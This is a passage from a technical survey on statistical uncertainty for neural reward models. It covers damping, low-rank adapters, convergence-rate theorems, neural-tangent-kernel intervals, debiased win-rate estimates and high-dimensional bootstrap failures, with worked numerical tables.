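The usual way to make the matrix invertible is to add a positive number $\delta$, called damping, to each entry on its diagonal. This is common in work on influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted for more, and need the same kind of inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that damping is equivalent to penalising the squared distance from the trained weights.

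In a direction with total information $i$, the damped variance is $1/(i + \delta)$. If $i$ is much larger than $\delta$, damping hardly changes the variance. If $i$ is zero, the variance is $1/\delta$, which does not depend on the data. The table shows the standard errors for the three-weight example, with $a = b = 0.92$.

| Damping $\delta$ | Weight $a$ | Reward for one more worked example | Reward for one more source |
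|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.109 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.1 |

The data determine the reward for a worked example, so its standard error is nearly the same in the first two rows. The standard error of the reward for a source could take any value, depending on $\delta$, and would be the same after 40,000 comparisons as after 400.

The formula has a Bayesian justification. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) derives the same kind of sum with the precision of a prior distribution in place of $\delta$. Someone who believed before seeing any data that each weight had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ should still believe it afterwards in directions about which the data give no information. But few people have such beliefs about the weights of a language model, and the prior does not guarantee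 coverage. A Laplace approximation of a reward head uses the same formula with far fewer weights.

Damping is harder to defend for the Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues and so imply negative variances. In one of Granziol's runs, the estimated eigenvalues for the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. Damping strong enough to make them all positive would be almost four times the largest eigenvalue, so it would dominate the variance in every direction. Part of the problem may be the choice of data. For Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, the negative eigenvalues vanished when Granziol used more of the model's own training data, but not when he used other text. The Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues, but it still has the zero eigenvalues.

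Approximating the matrix is also risky. A common shortcut keeps the curvature within each layer and ignores the interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model by random vectors, with and without those interactions. Omitting them produced an average relative error of 94%. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the error was 121%, and the direction of the approximate result was nearly unrelated to that of the exact one.

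Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix by sampling weights near the trained ones, which works for models with billions of weights. Their predictions of what happens after retraining are stable over a wide range of settings. But the sampler needs a penalty to keep it near the trained weights, and they say there is no rigorous way to choose the penalty's strength. In directions without information, the penalty determines the spread of the samples, just as damping does.

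### Low-rank adapters

Many developers train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They freeze an $m \times d$ weight matrix $W$ and add a product $BA$ to it, where $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536.

The reduction is large, but the two-weight example is itself an adapter with $m = d = r = 1$, and larger adapters have the same kind of symmetry. Multiplying $A$ by any invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $B$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged. Removing the resulting $r^2 = 64$ redundant directions leaves 65,472 effective parameters. That is still more than 62,000 comparisons can determine, and developers normally adapt many matrices at once. A single adapter with $r = 1$ has 8,191 effective parameters, or 0.13 per comparison, so a classical calculation is at least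 conceivable, with corrections for the high ratio of parameters to comparisons.

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, analyse an adapter on one layer of a network with a single output, as a reward model has. They treat the output as linear in $BA$ and assume that some adapter gives the true function. If every relevant low-rank change is detectable from the data, an exact formula gives the learning coefficient. For the adapter with $r = 8$, the coefficient is 32,736 (almost exactly half the number of adapter weights) if the correct update has rank 8, and 16,376 if the pretrained network needs no update.

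Even the smaller figure gives an excess loss of $16{,}376/62{,}000 = 0.26$ per comparison, while random guessing has a total loss of only 0.69. So 62,000 comparisons are far too few for the asymptotic formula to be accurate.

The frozen part of the network also affects what the data can determine. An update has no effect on the output if it acts only on combinations of inputs that never occur, or if later layers discard the result. Ferry and colleagues show that these blind spots can make more adapters indistinguishable and change the learning coefficient. In their experiments, the blind spots varied strongly between layers, but even a layer with many could have none in the low-rank directions that an adapter explores.

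An adapter also makes misspecification more likely. If the correct update has rank 20 and the adapter has rank $r = 8$, the confidence interval does not account for the error from using too low a rank.

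## Theorems about the learned reward function instead of the weights

A network's rewards may converge to the truth even though its weights cannot. Theorems about the reward function therefore do not need an invertible information matrix. They rely on other assumptions, such as a smooth reward, an extremely wide network or a random choice of which answers to label.

### How fast the rewards converge

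Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that estimated 130 scores from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot. A typical dataset for a reward model has half as many comparisons as answers, too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The network has to infer an answer's reward from answers with similar features, which works only if similar answers have similar rewards. Theorems express this assumption with a smoothness parameter $\beta$, roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the true reward function.

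Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate among ReLU networks of a prescribed size. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $d$ the dimension of the input and $k$ the number of possible answers. For a whole number $\beta$, the squared error of the rewards, added up over answers and averaged over prompts, is with probability $1-\delta$ at most

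$$C\left(c\,\sqrt{k}\,(\beta+1)^4\, d^{\,\beta+1} (\log n)^2\, n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The constant $c$ is universal but unspecified, and $C$ depends on the range of the rewards and on how well the comparisons connect the answers. A larger network can approximate the true reward better but also fits more noise, and the prescribed size balances these two errors.

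Sun and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a network that takes known, fixed features as its input. They first bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities, then convert this into a bound on the error in reward differences. In the theorem's best case, where very lopsided comparisons are rare, the error in a reward difference shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the number of layers. In Luo and colleagues' bound, the squared error shrinks at this rate, so the error itself shrinks more slowly.

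The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve each error bound when $\beta = 2$, ignoring logarithms. In classical theory, with a fixed number of parameters, the factor is only 4.

| Input dimension | Luo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{31}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 4,096 | $10^{1234}$ | $10^{617}$ |

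These theorems guarantee practically nothing for a typical 8-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 features. Extreme smoothness could improve the rate, but the constant in Luo and colleagues' bound contains $d^{\,\beta+1}$. With smoothness $\beta = d = 4{,}096$, that factor would be $4{,}096^{4{,}097}$.

Networks do much better than this in practice, probably because real rewards depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. The guarantees in the two theorems depend on the full input dimension, so they are no stronger when the reward has this structure.

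Even in 10 dimensions, the theorem prescribes a far larger network than any Luo and colleagues tested. They simulated prompts with 10 random coordinates, two possible answers and a wave-shaped reward. They trained networks with 4 to 4,096 neurons per layer and 3 to 13 layers on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each setting 50 times. Larger networks chose better answers up to a point and then got worse, but a broad range of sizes performed almost equally well. For smoothness $\beta = 2$, the theorem prescribes about a million neurons per layer and 48,384 layers. At this smoothness, the logarithmic factor also makes the bound's main term grow with the number of comparisons until there are about 1.2 million.

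### Clear preferences or close comparisons

A developer who only wants to pick the best answer can tolerate some error in the rewards. Luo and colleagues measure the loss by the regret, which is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer with the highest estimated reward. Their margin condition limits how often the choice is close. For every alternative answer, the share of prompts on which the best answer wins with probability below $1/2 + t$ must be at most a constant times $t^m$, where a larger $m$ means clearer preferences. If $E$ is the squared error of the rewards, the regret is then at most a constant times

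$$E^{(1+m)/(3+m)}.$$

Without a margin condition, $m$ is 0 and the exponent is 1/3. The exponent is 1/2 for $m = 1$ and approaches 1 as $m$ grows. For 10 inputs and $\beta = 2$, halving the regret bound takes about 2 million times as many comparisons without a margin condition, 16,384 times as many with $m = 1$, and close to 128 times as many when $m$ is very large.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues made between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by drawing their preference probabilities from the range 40% to 60%. A larger share of ambiguous comparisons led to higher and more variable regret. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons.

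Sun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that developers should compare answers with similar rewards. Their bound on the error in a reward difference contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one answer is preferred. This factor is 4 when both answers are equally likely to win and about 21 when one wins 95% of the time. The conclusions differ because the two analyses estimate different things. Clear preferences make it easier to identify the best answer, but a nearly certain outcome gives little information about the size of the reward difference.

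Neither theorem covers a fine-tuned language model. Luo and colleagues assume a fixed list of answers that enough comparisons connect to one another. Comparisons for language models usually form separate pairs, which makes the constant $C$ infinite. Sun and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward be any smooth function of a set of features, a much weaker assumption than a linear reward. But the features must stay fixed, most of the network's weights must be zero, the rest must lie between −1 and 1, and training must end close to the best possible fit. Fine-tuning changes the features, and language models usually have few weights that are exactly zero.

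### Why a rate is not an interval

Suppose a theorem guarantees an error of at most $c\,n^{-1/4}$ with an unknown $c$. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.1 if $c = 1$ and 5 if $c = 50$. The rate depends on $\beta$, which the developer also does not know.

These bounds also describe an average over prompts. If the root mean square error were known to be 0.5, at most a quarter of rewards could be off by more than 1, but the reward for any particular answer could be among them.

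A network that is too simple to represent the true reward exactly gives a biased estimate. At the network size that minimises total error, this bias can be about as large as the random error. If the bias equals one standard error, an ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the truth only 83% of the time. Statisticians can reduce the bias by using a larger network, but they then need a way to calculate the larger random error.

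### Wide networks as linear models

One way to calculate the random error is to approximate the network by a linear model. In a very wide network, training can fit the data while barely moving each weight, so the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$r_\theta(x) \approx r_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights, and its features are the network's gradients at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of the gradients for inputs $x$ and $x'$, and it measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for the other.

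Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, use this approximation to build confidence intervals. They study regression, in which every training input has a numerical label, and add a penalty $\mu$ on the squared distance from the starting weights. Training then ends at

$$\hat r(x) = s(x) + K(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X) + n\mu I\big]^{-1}\big(y - s(X)\big),$$

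where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels and $s$ is the output of the untrained network. The matrix in this formula has one row per data point, however many weights the network has, and the penalty guarantees that it is invertible.

The prediction varies with the dataset, which determines $X$ and $y$, and with the random start, which determines $s$. Averaging five networks with different starts cuts the variance due to the random start to a fifth but does not reduce the variance due to the dataset.

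Huang and colleagues remove the effect of the start with one extra network. It begins from the same weights as the main network and trains on the same inputs, but every label is zero. Its final output depends on the start and not on the real labels, so subtracting it from the main network's prediction leaves only the effect of the data. (More generally, the artificial labels are the average output of untrained networks, which is zero for the usual random start.)

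Suppose one training point has label 2, the kernel between it and a new input is half the kernel between the point and itself, and the penalty is negligible. If the untrained network outputs 0.4 for the training point and 0.6 for the new input, the trained network predicts $0.6 + 0.5 \times (2 - 0.4) = 1.4$ for the new input. The extra network predicts $0.6 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.4) = 0.4$, so the corrected prediction is the difference, 1.0. If the untrained outputs are −0.2 and −0.5, the two networks predict 0.6 and −0.4, and the difference is still 1.0.

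### Intervals from four networks

After the effect of the initialization is removed, only the variation between datasets remains to be estimated. The method that needs the least computation splits the data into two halves and trains a main and an extra network on each, four networks in total. If the corrected predictions are 1.0 and 1.4, their mean is 1.2 and its estimated standard error is 0.2. Two values give a poor estimate of the variance, so the right multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 3.7. This interval has the correct coverage in the limit of large $n$, but on average it is about five times as wide as it would be if the variance were known. With four batches and eight networks, it is only about 1.5 times as wide.

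Huang and colleagues also have a version that resamples the full dataset instead of splitting it. In experiments, they used four batches or four resamples. They generated 128 to 1,024 data points with 2 to 16 inputs, used networks with 32 hidden neurons per data point, and repeated each setting 100 times.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, simulated data | Coverage, real datasets with added noise |
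|---|---|---|
| Splitting into batches | 95–99% | 97.5–100% |
| Resampling | 97–100% | 92.5–100% |
| Dropout | 86–99% | 67.5–90% |

Dropout, the comparison method, randomly switches off neurons and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took three standard regression datasets, treated the recorded label of a test point as the truth, and added new random noise to the training labels 40 times. In a second set of simulations, the lowest coverage of their two methods was 94%.

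These tests are easier than reward modelling. In the main simulation, the test point lies at the centre of the training inputs. The label noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the intervals are 0.015 to 0.16 wide, so the noise contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty. Label noise contributes a great deal in preference data, where the better answer may lose 30% of its comparisons.

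The theory requires an infinitely wide network, random initial weights, squared loss, and training on the full dataset until convergence. Fine-tuning a language model violates all four conditions. It starts from pretrained weights, uses small batches, and often ends after one or two passes through the data. It also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, under which the trained function no longer depends linearly on the labels. Subtracting the extra network's output therefore does not exactly remove the effect of the initial weights. Huang and colleagues leave other losses to future work.

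The linear approximation can be very restrictive, for example when the reward head's weights all start at zero. Small changes in the layers below then have no effect on the reward, so the gradients for those layers are zero. The linearised model is therefore a head on frozen features, and it leaves out any improvement from adapting those features.

The interval covers the function that the same penalised method would learn from unlimited data of the same kind, which is also probably not the target a developer has in mind. In the earlier example where training never moves the weight for sources, the extra network has the same starting value, so subtraction gives zero for every dataset. The interval for the value of a source would therefore be centred at zero with zero width, even if annotators value sources highly.

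### As many neurons as data points

The number of neurons does not have to be practically infinite. Shen and Bellec (2020), in *Asymptotic normality and confidence intervals for derivatives of 2-layers neural network*, let the numbers of data points, inputs and neurons grow in fixed proportions. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and they train only the second layer, with squared loss and a ridge penalty, so the number of fitted parameters $p$ equals the number of neurons.

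They assume that the inputs are independent normal variables and that the labels come from

$$y = b_0 + b^\top x + G(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $G$ is a random nonlinear function with mean zero. Their intervals are for the linear coefficients $b$. With the number of data points only proportional to the number of inputs, earlier work suggests that such a network can learn just the linear part, so $G$ acts as extra noise. Shen and Bellec prove that a weighted average of the trained network's derivatives at the training points, plus a correction, is approximately normal. Solving for one coefficient then gives an interval with the right coverage in the limit, except possibly for a small number of coefficients that the theorem does not identify.

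The squared length of the interval is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{mean squared training error}}{\big(1 - \mathrm{tr}(H)/n\big)^2},$$

where $H$ is the matrix that turns the training labels into fitted values. The second fraction is a standard estimate of a model's error on new data, known as generalized cross-validation. This explains a result that surprised Shen and Bellec, which is that the length of their intervals follows the network's prediction error as the number of neurons changes.

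With a small penalty, prediction error peaks when there are about as many fitted parameters as data points. A simple case shows the size of the effect. If the labels are pure noise, the features are independent normal variables and the penalty is almost zero, then the length relative to a model without features is

| $p/n$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

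Near $p = n$, the network can barely fit every label, and only with large, erratic weights. With many more neurons, it can fit the labels using small weights, so the noise distorts the fit less. Shen and Bellec confirmed the rise and fall in interval length in simulations with 300 data points and 100 inputs, and the lengths closely matched their formula. In many of their settings, an infinitely wide network gave the shortest intervals. When the linear signal had twice the variance of everything else, ReLU networks with a small penalty gave shorter intervals than other common activation functions. When it had half the variance, common activation functions could do worse than a special class whose average slope is zero.

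Valid intervals are therefore possible even with more parameters than data points. Shen and Bellec allow first-layer weights trained on separate data, so their first layer resembles a frozen pretrained network. But they assume normally distributed inputs, and text doesn't meet that assumption. A theorem about the coefficients of a linear part also leaves out the nonlinear part of the reward, which the developer needs to compare two answers. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) bounds how quickly the approximation error of networks with random inner weights falls as they gain neurons.

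### Averages are easier than single answers

A developer often needs the average reward over many prompts rather than the reward of one answer, for example when deciding whether a new language model is better than an old one. This average can have a valid confidence interval with a width of order $1/\sqrt n$ even if the network learns the reward function much more slowly.

Suppose $q(x)$ is the probability that annotators prefer the new model's answer to prompt $x$, and $\hat q(x)$ is a reward model's estimate of it. Annotators label prompt $x$ with probability $e(x)$. Let $T_i$ be 1 if they labelled prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if they preferred the new answer. The debiased estimate of the new model's win rate is

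$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i) + \frac{T_i}{e(x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat q(x_i)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the reward model's prediction, and the second uses the labelled prompts to estimate and remove its average error. If the developer must also estimate the labelling probability, as $\hat e$, the remaining bias is the average of

$$\big(\hat q - q\big)\left(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

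This is a product of two errors. If each shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible next to the sampling error.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) prove that ReLU networks can meet this condition if the functions they estimate are smooth enough. Their theory covers both logistic and squared loss and allows the network to get deeper as the data grow. They apply it to data on about 300,000 customers of an American retailer, with 150 variables per customer, to estimate how catalogues affect purchases and to compare rules for choosing who receives one. A catalogue can cost almost a dollar to send, so the average profit of a rule matters more than the exact effect on any one customer. The networks did at least as well as the best methods in an earlier study of the same data.

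The smoothness condition is hard for a reward model to satisfy. At the rate $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $\beta$ exceeds $d/2$, so with 4,096 features the reward function would need more than 2,048 derivatives. Luo and colleagues' slower bound never shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, however smooth the reward is.

But a developer who randomly chooses which prompts to label knows $e(x)$ exactly. The bias is then zero for any reward model fixed before the labels arrived, whether or not it is smooth, well specified or fully trained.

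For example, suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and asks annotators to label a random 1,000 of them. An existing reward model predicts an average win rate for the new model of 58% over all prompts and 57% over the labelled ones. Annotators prefer the new model on 53% of the labelled prompts. The debiased estimate is $58 - 57 + 53 = 54\%$. The intervals below assume that the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts and explain a corresponding share of the variation in the labels.

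| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58% | 57.6% to 58.4% |
| Labels alone | 53% | 49.9% to 56.1% |
| Debiased | 54% | 51.1% to 56.9% |

The first interval doesn't account for the reward model's error, so it is far too narrow. The debiased interval is only about 8% narrower than the one from labels alone, because individual preferences are so noisy that even a good reward model explains little of their variation.

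The reward model must not have trained on the same 1,000 labels. A network with billions of weights could memorise them, and then every $y_i - \hat q(x_i)$ would be zero and the correction would vanish. Farrell and colleagues avoid splitting the data by limiting the complexity of the network, but a reward model of this size needs separate labels, or several models that each predict only labels they were not trained on.

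Estimating an average reward is harder than estimating a win rate, because the Bradley-Terry reward difference is a nonlinear function of the preference probability. If the true probability is 0.8, the difference is 1.39. A reward model that predicts 0.9 gives 2.20, and the standard correction lowers this to 1.09 on average, which is closer but still wrong. Knowing the labelling probabilities does not remove this error, so the reward model must be accurate.

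A developer who reuses old comparisons to evaluate a new language model must weight each old answer by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old model was. If the new model gives every token in a 500-token answer a probability 5% higher, the weight is $1.05^{500}$, or about 39 billion. A few such answers would dominate the average, and the normal approximation would fail at any realistic sample size. Collecting labels for the new model's own answers avoids these weights.

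## The bootstrap with many parameters

Most of the intervals so far rely on a formula for how much an estimate varies from one dataset to the next. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated training. A developer resamples the data, refits the model on each new dataset and measures how much the results differ. This is attractive for neural networks because it requires no information matrix and can be applied to anything computed from the model. But the classical proof that it works again assumes few parameters and many data points.

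### Two ways to resample

The pairs bootstrap has four steps. ("Pair" here means a data point's features and its label, not two answers.)

1. Draw $n$ comparisons at random from the original $n$, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the reward head on this resample and compute the quantity of interest, such as the reward difference between two answers.
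3. Repeat the first two steps, usually at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

The residual bootstrap keeps every data point's features and changes only the labels. In ordinary regression, it fits the model, adds a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value and refits on these new labels. A preference label is 0 or 1, so for a reward head the bootstrap instead redraws each label using the win probability that the fitted model predicts.

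In the example with 400 comparisons and 280 wins, the two methods are equivalent. The number of wins in a new dataset has a mean of 280 and a standard deviation of 9.2, and the refitted weight has a standard deviation of about 0.109, the same as the classical standard error.

With more features, the two methods estimate different variances. Let $k_i$ be the number of times comparison $i$ appears in a resample, which has mean 1 and variance close to 1. If $n$ is large and the number of weights is fixed, the refitted weights $\hat w^*$ satisfy

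$$\hat w^* - \hat w \;\approx\; \hat J^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (k_i - 1)(y_i - p_i)\,\Delta h_i .$$

In the pairs bootstrap, only the counts $k_i$ are random, and they give $\hat w^*$ the sandwich variance $\hat J^{-1}\hat V\hat J^{-1}/n$. Its confidence intervals therefore have the right width even if the preference model is wrong. The residual bootstrap gives the classical variance because it assumes the fitted model is correct. With few parameters and a correct model, the two variances are close.

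The approximation assumes that a resample has nearly the same curvature matrix as the original data, which is true only if there are far more comparisons than weights. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, cite older theorems that allow the number of weights $p$ to grow slowly with the sample size $n$. These theorems require $p^{1+\delta}/n$ to tend to zero for some $\delta > 0$ for the pairs bootstrap, and $p^2/n$ to tend to zero for the residual bootstrap.

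### One interval too wide, the other too narrow

El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regression with $p/n$ held constant. They asked only for a valid interval for a single weight, with a correct model and independent errors. Their formulas for least squares with normal features give these ratios of the estimated variance to the true one:

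| $p/n$ | Pairs bootstrap | Residual bootstrap | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The jackknife refits the model $n$ times, leaving out one data point each time, and scales up the differences.

In simulations with 500 data points and $p/n = 0.3$, 95% intervals from the residual bootstrap miss the true weight 10–15% of the time. At $p/n = 0.5$, they miss it about 20% of the time. Intervals from the pairs bootstrap almost never miss it at 0.5, because they are 80% wider than necessary.

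All three errors look small at $p/n = 0.06$, the ratio in Liu, Lu and Sun's application, but normal features are a favourable case. El Karoui and Purdom also multiplied each data point's features by a random factor, so that some points had much more influence than others. Least-squares intervals from the pairs bootstrap were then up to 15% too wide at $p/n = 0.1$, and up to 3.5 times the correct width at 0.5. For least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, the intervals missed the true value less than 1% of the time even at $p/n = 0.1$ with normal features. Reward heads probably resemble the case with unequal influence, since two nearly identical answers have a small feature difference and two very different answers have a large one.

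The residual bootstrap fails because of overfitting. A least-squares fit with $p$ weights absorbs a share $p/n$ of the noise, so the residuals have only $1 - p/n$ times the variance of the true errors. Adding resampled residuals to the fitted values therefore simulates data that are less noisy than the real data.

The pairs bootstrap fails because resamples contain duplicates, leaving each with only about 63% of the distinct data points. With 150 features and 500 data points, the ratio of features to data points, $p/n$, is 0.3, but a resample has about 316 distinct points and an effective ratio of 0.47. The refits so vary more than the original estimate would across new datasets. Once $p/n$ exceeds 0.63, a resample has fewer distinct points than features, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

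For a reward head, the pairs bootstrap breaks down at a much lower ratio of features to comparisons. Duplicates don't affect whether the data are separated, so only the distinct comparisons matter, and a resample contains about 63% of them. At the signal strength $R^2 = 5$, this lowers the highest ratio that allows a finite estimate from about 0.325 to $0.63 \times 0.325 = 0.205$. A head with 2,048 features needs about 10,000 comparisons instead of 6,300.

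Labels redrawn from the fitted model are too predictable because overfitting makes the fitted rewards too spread out. Refitting to these labels inflates the weights a second time, which moves percentile intervals further from the true values.

### Which variance and which bias

*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque et al., 2024) extends this analysis to ridge and penalised logistic regression, including cases with more weights than data points. Its discussion of related work reverses the direction of the two errors that El Karoui and Purdom found, but its own results agree with theirs when there are more data points than weights.

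The pairs bootstrap, the jackknife and subsampling (refitting on random subsets drawn without replacement) try to estimate how the weights would vary if both the features and the labels were new. The residual bootstrap estimates how they would vary if only the labels were new. For a reward model, the first kind of variation includes the choice of prompts and answers, while the second comes only from annotators labeling the same answers again.

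A penalty adds bias, which one can try to estimate from the gap between the original fit and the average refit. For ridge regression with normal features, Clarté and colleagues derive how quickly each method's error shrinks as data accumulate. Dividing these errors by the true variance or squared bias gives:

| Method | Relative error in the variance | Relative error in the squared bias |
|---|---|---|
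| Pairs bootstrap | of order $(p/n)^2$ | does not shrink |
| Jackknife | of order $p/n$ | of order $p/n$ |
| Residual bootstrap | of order $p/n$ | of order $p/n$ |
| Subsampling, fixed share | does not shrink | does not shrink |

The pairs bootstrap is the best of the four for estimating variance, but it is almost useless for estimating bias. The penalty pulls the original fit and the refits towards zero by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them is tiny even when the bias is large. The residual bootstrap can measure how far the penalty pulls the refits from the weights that generated their labels, because those are the fitted weights, which are known.

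The subsampling result may be due to how the variance is scaled. The paper rescales it by $1 - r$, where $r$ is the share of data in each subset, but the classical factor is $(1-r)/r$. Using $1 - r$ would leave the variance too large by a factor of $1/r$, however much data there is.

The results for logistic regression are similar. All the methods recover the true variance when there are many data points per weight, and the jackknife gives an upper bound. With a weak penalty, the variance peaks when there are about as many weights as data points.

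### More parameters than data

When weights outnumber data points and the penalty is weak, both bootstraps underestimate the variance. The model fits every label almost exactly, so the residuals are close to zero and the residual bootstrap has almost no noise to resample. The pairs bootstrap overestimated the variance before, but now it misses the variation that comes from the span of the training features. Ridge weights always lie in that span, which would change with a new dataset, but every resample stays within the original one.

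A better penalty reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Suppose ridge regression has half as many data points as weights, the true weights, the signal and the label noise each have variance 1, and the penalty minimises prediction error. Solving Clarté and colleagues' equations then gives a mean squared error of 0.78 per weight, of which 0.17 is variance and 0.61 is squared bias. The table shows how often intervals centred on the estimate would cover the true weight, averaged over all weights.

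| Variance used for a 95% interval | Value | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True variance with new features and labels | 0.17 | 64% |
| Pairs bootstrap | 0.07 | 45% |
| True variance with new labels only | 0.11 | 53% |
| Residual bootstrap | 0.06 | 41% |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.78 | 95% |

These values depend only on the ratio of data points to weights. A dataset ten times larger with ten times as many weights would give the same coverage, so the methods are inconsistent in this setting. Even knowing the exact variance would not correct the coverage, because most of the error is bias. The Bayesian interval accounts for this bias, but only because the calculation uses the correct prior for the weights.

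### Repairs

The simplest repairs rescale the residuals or the variance estimate. For least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the leverage of data point $i$, corrects the residual bootstrap in El Karoui and Purdom's simulations. The analogous adjustment for the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, does not help. They had more success using leave-one-out errors, rescaled to the right variance. Each of these is the error on one data point of a model fitted without that point. Multiplying the jackknife variance by $1 - p/n$ works for normal features but barely helps when data points have unequal influence.

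Shrinking the random counts in the pairs bootstrap towards 1 brought the error rate of 95% intervals to between 5% and 6%. The right amount of shrinkage depends on the distribution of the features, and small mistakes have large effects. At $p/n = 0.5$, using a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.92 makes the variance about 30% too large.

Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap*, instead change the size of the resample. In their example with 500 data points and 150 features, the correct 95% bound on the total error of all the weights is 1.197. The standard pairs bootstrap gives 1.820, and their method gives 1.176 by drawing 651 points with replacement instead of 500. The larger resample contains about 73% of the original points. To find the resample size, their algorithm repeatedly simulates data from the assumed model and refits it, so the method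 loses one of the main advantages of the pairs bootstrap, which is that it does not require a correct model.

Liang and Ma's July 2026 proposal avoids duplicates. They train a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on the features and labels together. They then draw new datasets from it and refit the regression on each. Their main theorem is that the ratio of the bootstrap variance to the true variance converges to 1 for any weighted sum of the coefficients fixed in advance, even if $p/n$ tends to a constant below 1.

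The theorem assumes a correct linear model with normal errors. The density of the features must fall off at least as fast as a normal density in every direction, and their variance must not be close to zero or extremely large in any direction. The diffusion model's error must also vanish at every noise level, not just in the final output. Liang and Ma show why with a generator that produces a nearly zero feature vector with probability $1/n^2$. Its output converges to the true distribution by a standard measure of distance, but very occasionally a whole dataset consists of such vectors. The estimated weights then become enormous, which makes the bootstrap variance exceed the true one by a factor of at least $n^{2n}$.

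They prove that sufficiently accurate generators exist for several structured families of distributions, but not that training a neural network will find one. In simulations with 500 data points and ratios from 0.1 to 0.5, the variance was close to correct when the features were independent, whether or not they were normally distributed. When data points had unequal influence, the method reduced the error of the pairs bootstrap at the higher ratios but did not eliminate it. Adding random noise to ordinary resamples did not help. Training the generator on residuals alone did not help either, because the residuals are already too small.

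Applying the theorem to a reward head would require extending it from least squares to logistic regression. The generator would also have to learn the joint distribution of thousands of language-model features from the same comparisons, which are too few to determine the head's weights precisely.

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, accept the bias of a penalised model and require only that 80% intervals contain 80% of the true coefficients on average, not that each interval has 80% coverage. Bayesian intervals achieve this if the penalty matches the distribution of the coefficients. The pairs bootstrap does not, even in ridge regression with an ideal penalty, and its average coverage falls further below the target as features are added.

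The replacement is for the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. For each coefficient, the method combines the data, adjusted for the other selected features, with the prior distribution that the lasso implies. With 100 data points and about as many features, average coverage was 79.6% when the coefficients followed that prior, 91% when only ten were nonzero, and 69% when most of them clustered at two large values. With 1,000 data points, average coverage was about 80% both when the coefficients followed the prior and when most of them clustered. On data from 120 rats and 18,975 genes, the method took 1.2 seconds, while an older method that removes the lasso's bias took over six hours.

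Coverage is highest for coefficients near zero and lowest for large ones, which often contribute most to the difference in reward between two answers. Good average coverage across thousands of weights therefore does not imply good coverage for that difference.

### The cost of retraining

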